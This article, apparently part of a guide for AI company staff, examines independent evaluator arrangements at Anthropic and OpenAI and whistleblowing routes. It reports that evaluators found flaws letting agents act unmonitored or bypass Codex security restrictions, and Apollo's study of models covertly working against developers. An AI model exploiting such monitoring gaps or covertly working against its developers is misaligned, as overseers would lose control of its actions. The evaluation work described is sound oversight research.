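On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day, including giving evaluators access like an employee's. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence".

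Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that published findings would reveal trade secrets, or that evaluators would take those secrets to a competitor. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and what they published. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve the full text of reports.

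One measure under discussion was to have company employees observe the embedded teams at work. Evaluators can read logs while being observed, but few staff would criticise their manager to an evaluator with another employee present. On 14 October METR proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff. It also wanted timely publication and openness about any redactions or limits on access.

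### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the withheld information.

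Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. If the evaluator with ten failed runs worked at Anthropic, she could tell METR about the runs, the basic tools and the two extra weeks her manager refused. METR could check the logs itself and publish the number of runs, which doesn't seem to fall into any of the excluded categories.

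The exclusions would matter more in a dispute like the one over GPT-6 Astra's monitorability. An Anthropic employee could tell METR that a new model's written reasoning had become less informative, but she could not describe the architecture she thought had caused it. If the company's lawyers had advised on the wording of a system card, the exclusion for privileged material might also prevent METR from hearing part of an argument over it.

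METR's earlier work suggests that internal criticism at Anthropic reaches METR. For a review of Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk, METR (2025) interviewed key employees and received an unredacted draft of the critique by the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on similar material from a later review, including answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version of a report.

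Anthropic did not use its veto over METR's criticism of the Opus 4.6 staff survey. METR published two more reviews in October and November, each on a section of Anthropic's August risk report.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons. An employee who doubted a biological evaluation might therefore find that the outsiders best able to understand her concerns had the least freedom to publish them. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

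### OpenAI's pilot and later agreements

Outsiders had worked inside OpenAI twice during the summer, before the pledges. For the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first offered METR and Redwood Research two days on site. The time on site grew to six days over three visits, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

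Besides accepting OpenAI's redactions, the researchers changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's feedback, but said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them, but acknowledged that some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a worry that developers might stop inviting evaluators after serious incidents. This is harder for readers to allow for than a redaction, because they can't see which sentences were softened. An employee who gave the investigators a damaging detail could not be sure how prominently it would appear.

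They also had far more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). An employee who knew which of the 70,000 messages mattered could have saved them a lot of work.

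The other project was a pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August, starting the day after OpenAI's staff discovered the company's connection to the attack. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They worked on company devices that never left the building, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site.

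The pilot succeeded as a technical test. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. They also found a possible way for agents running in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to bypass security restrictions and act with a user's full permissions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

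OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary, which OpenAI had the right to redact. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, so a reader can't tell which findings, if any, OpenAI removed. Some earlier evaluations allowed such disclosure. After METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, for example, Lucas Sato was able to list what METR had withheld, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning. The summary of the pilot had to leave out some detail, since instructions for blinding a monitor would help an attacker, but disclosing that something was missing would not have given those instructions away. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

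#### The four agreements of November

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research and the research labs Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The one-page accord, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in September, calls for independent evaluation but doesn't explain how it should work.

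Apollo's terms have the clearest consequences for staff. Its team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to. Apollo can publish information from those conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

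If OpenAI let Apollo speak to the evaluator with ten runs, she could point to the test logs, and Apollo could count the runs itself. OpenAI could ask Apollo to redact the number as confidential, but not merely because it was embarrassing. If her manager had refused the extra two weeks in conversation, there might be no record, and Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation to publish it. Requiring confirmation is sensible because employees can be mistaken or repeat gossip, but it works worst for facts that only a person can supply, such as who asked for more time and what the answer was.

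The other three agreements are narrower:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI conceded that this was less than METR had proposed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

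OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would cover how test results inform decisions to release a model, which is the topic closest to the disputes over GPT-4o and Astra.

thezvi welcomed the agreements but concluded that they fell well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors have no access to Slack, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mikita Balesni recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI. He asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", since Altman had already promised employee-like access. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it may still keep the promise.

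### Whether staff can rely on an evaluator

An evaluator that depended on a company's fees would have a reason to play down an employee's complaint. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. It also reported raising about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, so they can't, for example, hold its shares or take its funding.

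METR depends on the companies much more for access than for money. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and no law obliges either of them to admit METR in particular. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Anthropic compared its arrangement to that of the examiners whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The comparison is too favorable, because a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

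The published accounts of both arrangements don't mention whether METR could take a finding to a regulator before publishing it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act could protect individual METR researchers who reported a suspected violation, but it would not stop the company from ending METR's access. METR does speak to governments, and its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the Hugging Face attack. But an employee who wants a regulator to know something is better off telling the regulator herself, since the law is much more likely to protect her if she does.

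In the scores below, an arrangement gets two points if it serves an employee with a concern well, one if it serves her partly, and none if it doesn't.

| | Anthropic and METR, from October 2026 | OpenAI pilot with METR and Redwood, July–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the evaluator? | Anthropic chooses; METR takes no fee (1) | OpenAI admits the evaluators; METR takes no fee (1) |
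| Who can end its access? | Anthropic, with no reported minimum term (0) | OpenAI; the pilot lasted three weeks (0) |
| Can staff approach it unasked? | Yes, Anthropic encourages them to share information (2) | Access to some technical staff only, with an escort on site (0) |
| Can it report to a regulator? | No reported right, but officials can read what it publishes (1) | No reported right, and only a broad summary is public (0) |
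| Who controls publication? | METR, subject to narrow redactions it can dispute (2) | OpenAI could redact, and evaluators could not disclose this (0) |
| Total out of 10 | 6 | 1 |

The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI because METR and Redwood designed the pilot with the company to test a monitoring system, not to hear from worried staff. Apollo's terms would earn another point for publication because Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

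Even under Anthropic's arrangement, California's whistleblower laws don't protect what an employee tells METR, so she would be safer if she also sent her concern to her manager in writing. British staff may be better protected if Anthropic's encouragement to talk to METR counts as an authorised procedure.

It may also be difficult to keep her name from the company. METR's team uses Anthropic's hardware, so Anthropic could probably read messages stored on it. Storing them on outside systems is also risky. METR disclosed in August that it had suffered two security incidents earlier in the year, though it believed the attackers had not accessed any sensitive information.

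### Third Opinion

An employee may want to know whether her concern is sound before she reports it to anyone. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) runs a free service for this called Third Opinion. She sends a question that contains no confidential information, anonymously if she wishes. AIWI helps her word it, finds independent experts on the subject and passes on their answers.

The evaluator could ask a statistician whether ten failures in ten attempts, with one basic set of tools, would justify claiming that a system can't do a task. The statistician could explain the 26% upper bound without knowing the company or the model. SB 53 protects her only if she has "reasonable cause" for her belief, and an independent expert's agreement would be some evidence of that. An expert could also keep her from making a weak complaint by explaining what other evidence might support the company's claim.

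The service is less useful when the concern is about the confidential information itself, such as an unreleased architecture that might make a model's reasoning unreadable. The experts also can't know what other evidence the company has. A very specific question might identify the person who asked it.

Asking the question also gives her no legal protection. AIWI and its experts are private parties, so if she reveals a secret by mistake, the company can treat it as a breach of confidentiality. Her conversations with them are not normally privileged, and a court could order AIWI to hand over any records it had kept. None of the insiders in the cases described earlier has publicly said they used Third Opinion, though people who wanted anonymous advice would have little reason to disclose it afterwards. This makes it hard to judge how well the service works in practice.

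### Legal help

An insider must keep confidential details from Third Opinion's experts but can usually share them with a lawyer, who has a duty to keep them secret. The lawyer can work out whether the concern involves a breach of law, a danger the law recognises, or neither. The lawyer can also advise on whom to tell, which could matter as much as the strength of the evidence.

Several nonprofits help people who can't easily find or afford such a lawyer. Whistleblower Aid represents whistleblowers, and its clients have included Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents in 2021. The Signals Network helps whistleblowers obtain legal, psychological and media support. Psst offers an encrypted online "safe" where technology workers can leave information. Psst's lawyers can look for others with similar concerns so that people don't have to come forward alone. This could help when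 many employees have each seen part of a problem, but not when only two people know about it and one stays silent.

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the OpenAI group behind "Right to Warn" without charge. The SEC requires anonymous whistleblowers, like those who complained about OpenAI's exit agreements, to have a lawyer to qualify for a reward. A lawyer can therefore sometimes help AI company staff reach the regulator anonymously.

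A lawyer can't turn a newspaper interview into a protected disclosure or stop a company from dismissing someone. Transformer notes that most OpenAI staff work at will, meaning the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and that they could lose lucrative future payouts. A lawsuit might eventually recover some of that money, but the employee would have to live without it until then.

Lawyer-client confidentiality doesn't give an employee a general right to copy company files. If she takes thousands of test logs to prove her point, the company may gain a lawful and easily proven reason to dismiss her. She should speak to a lawyer before she copies or sends anything.
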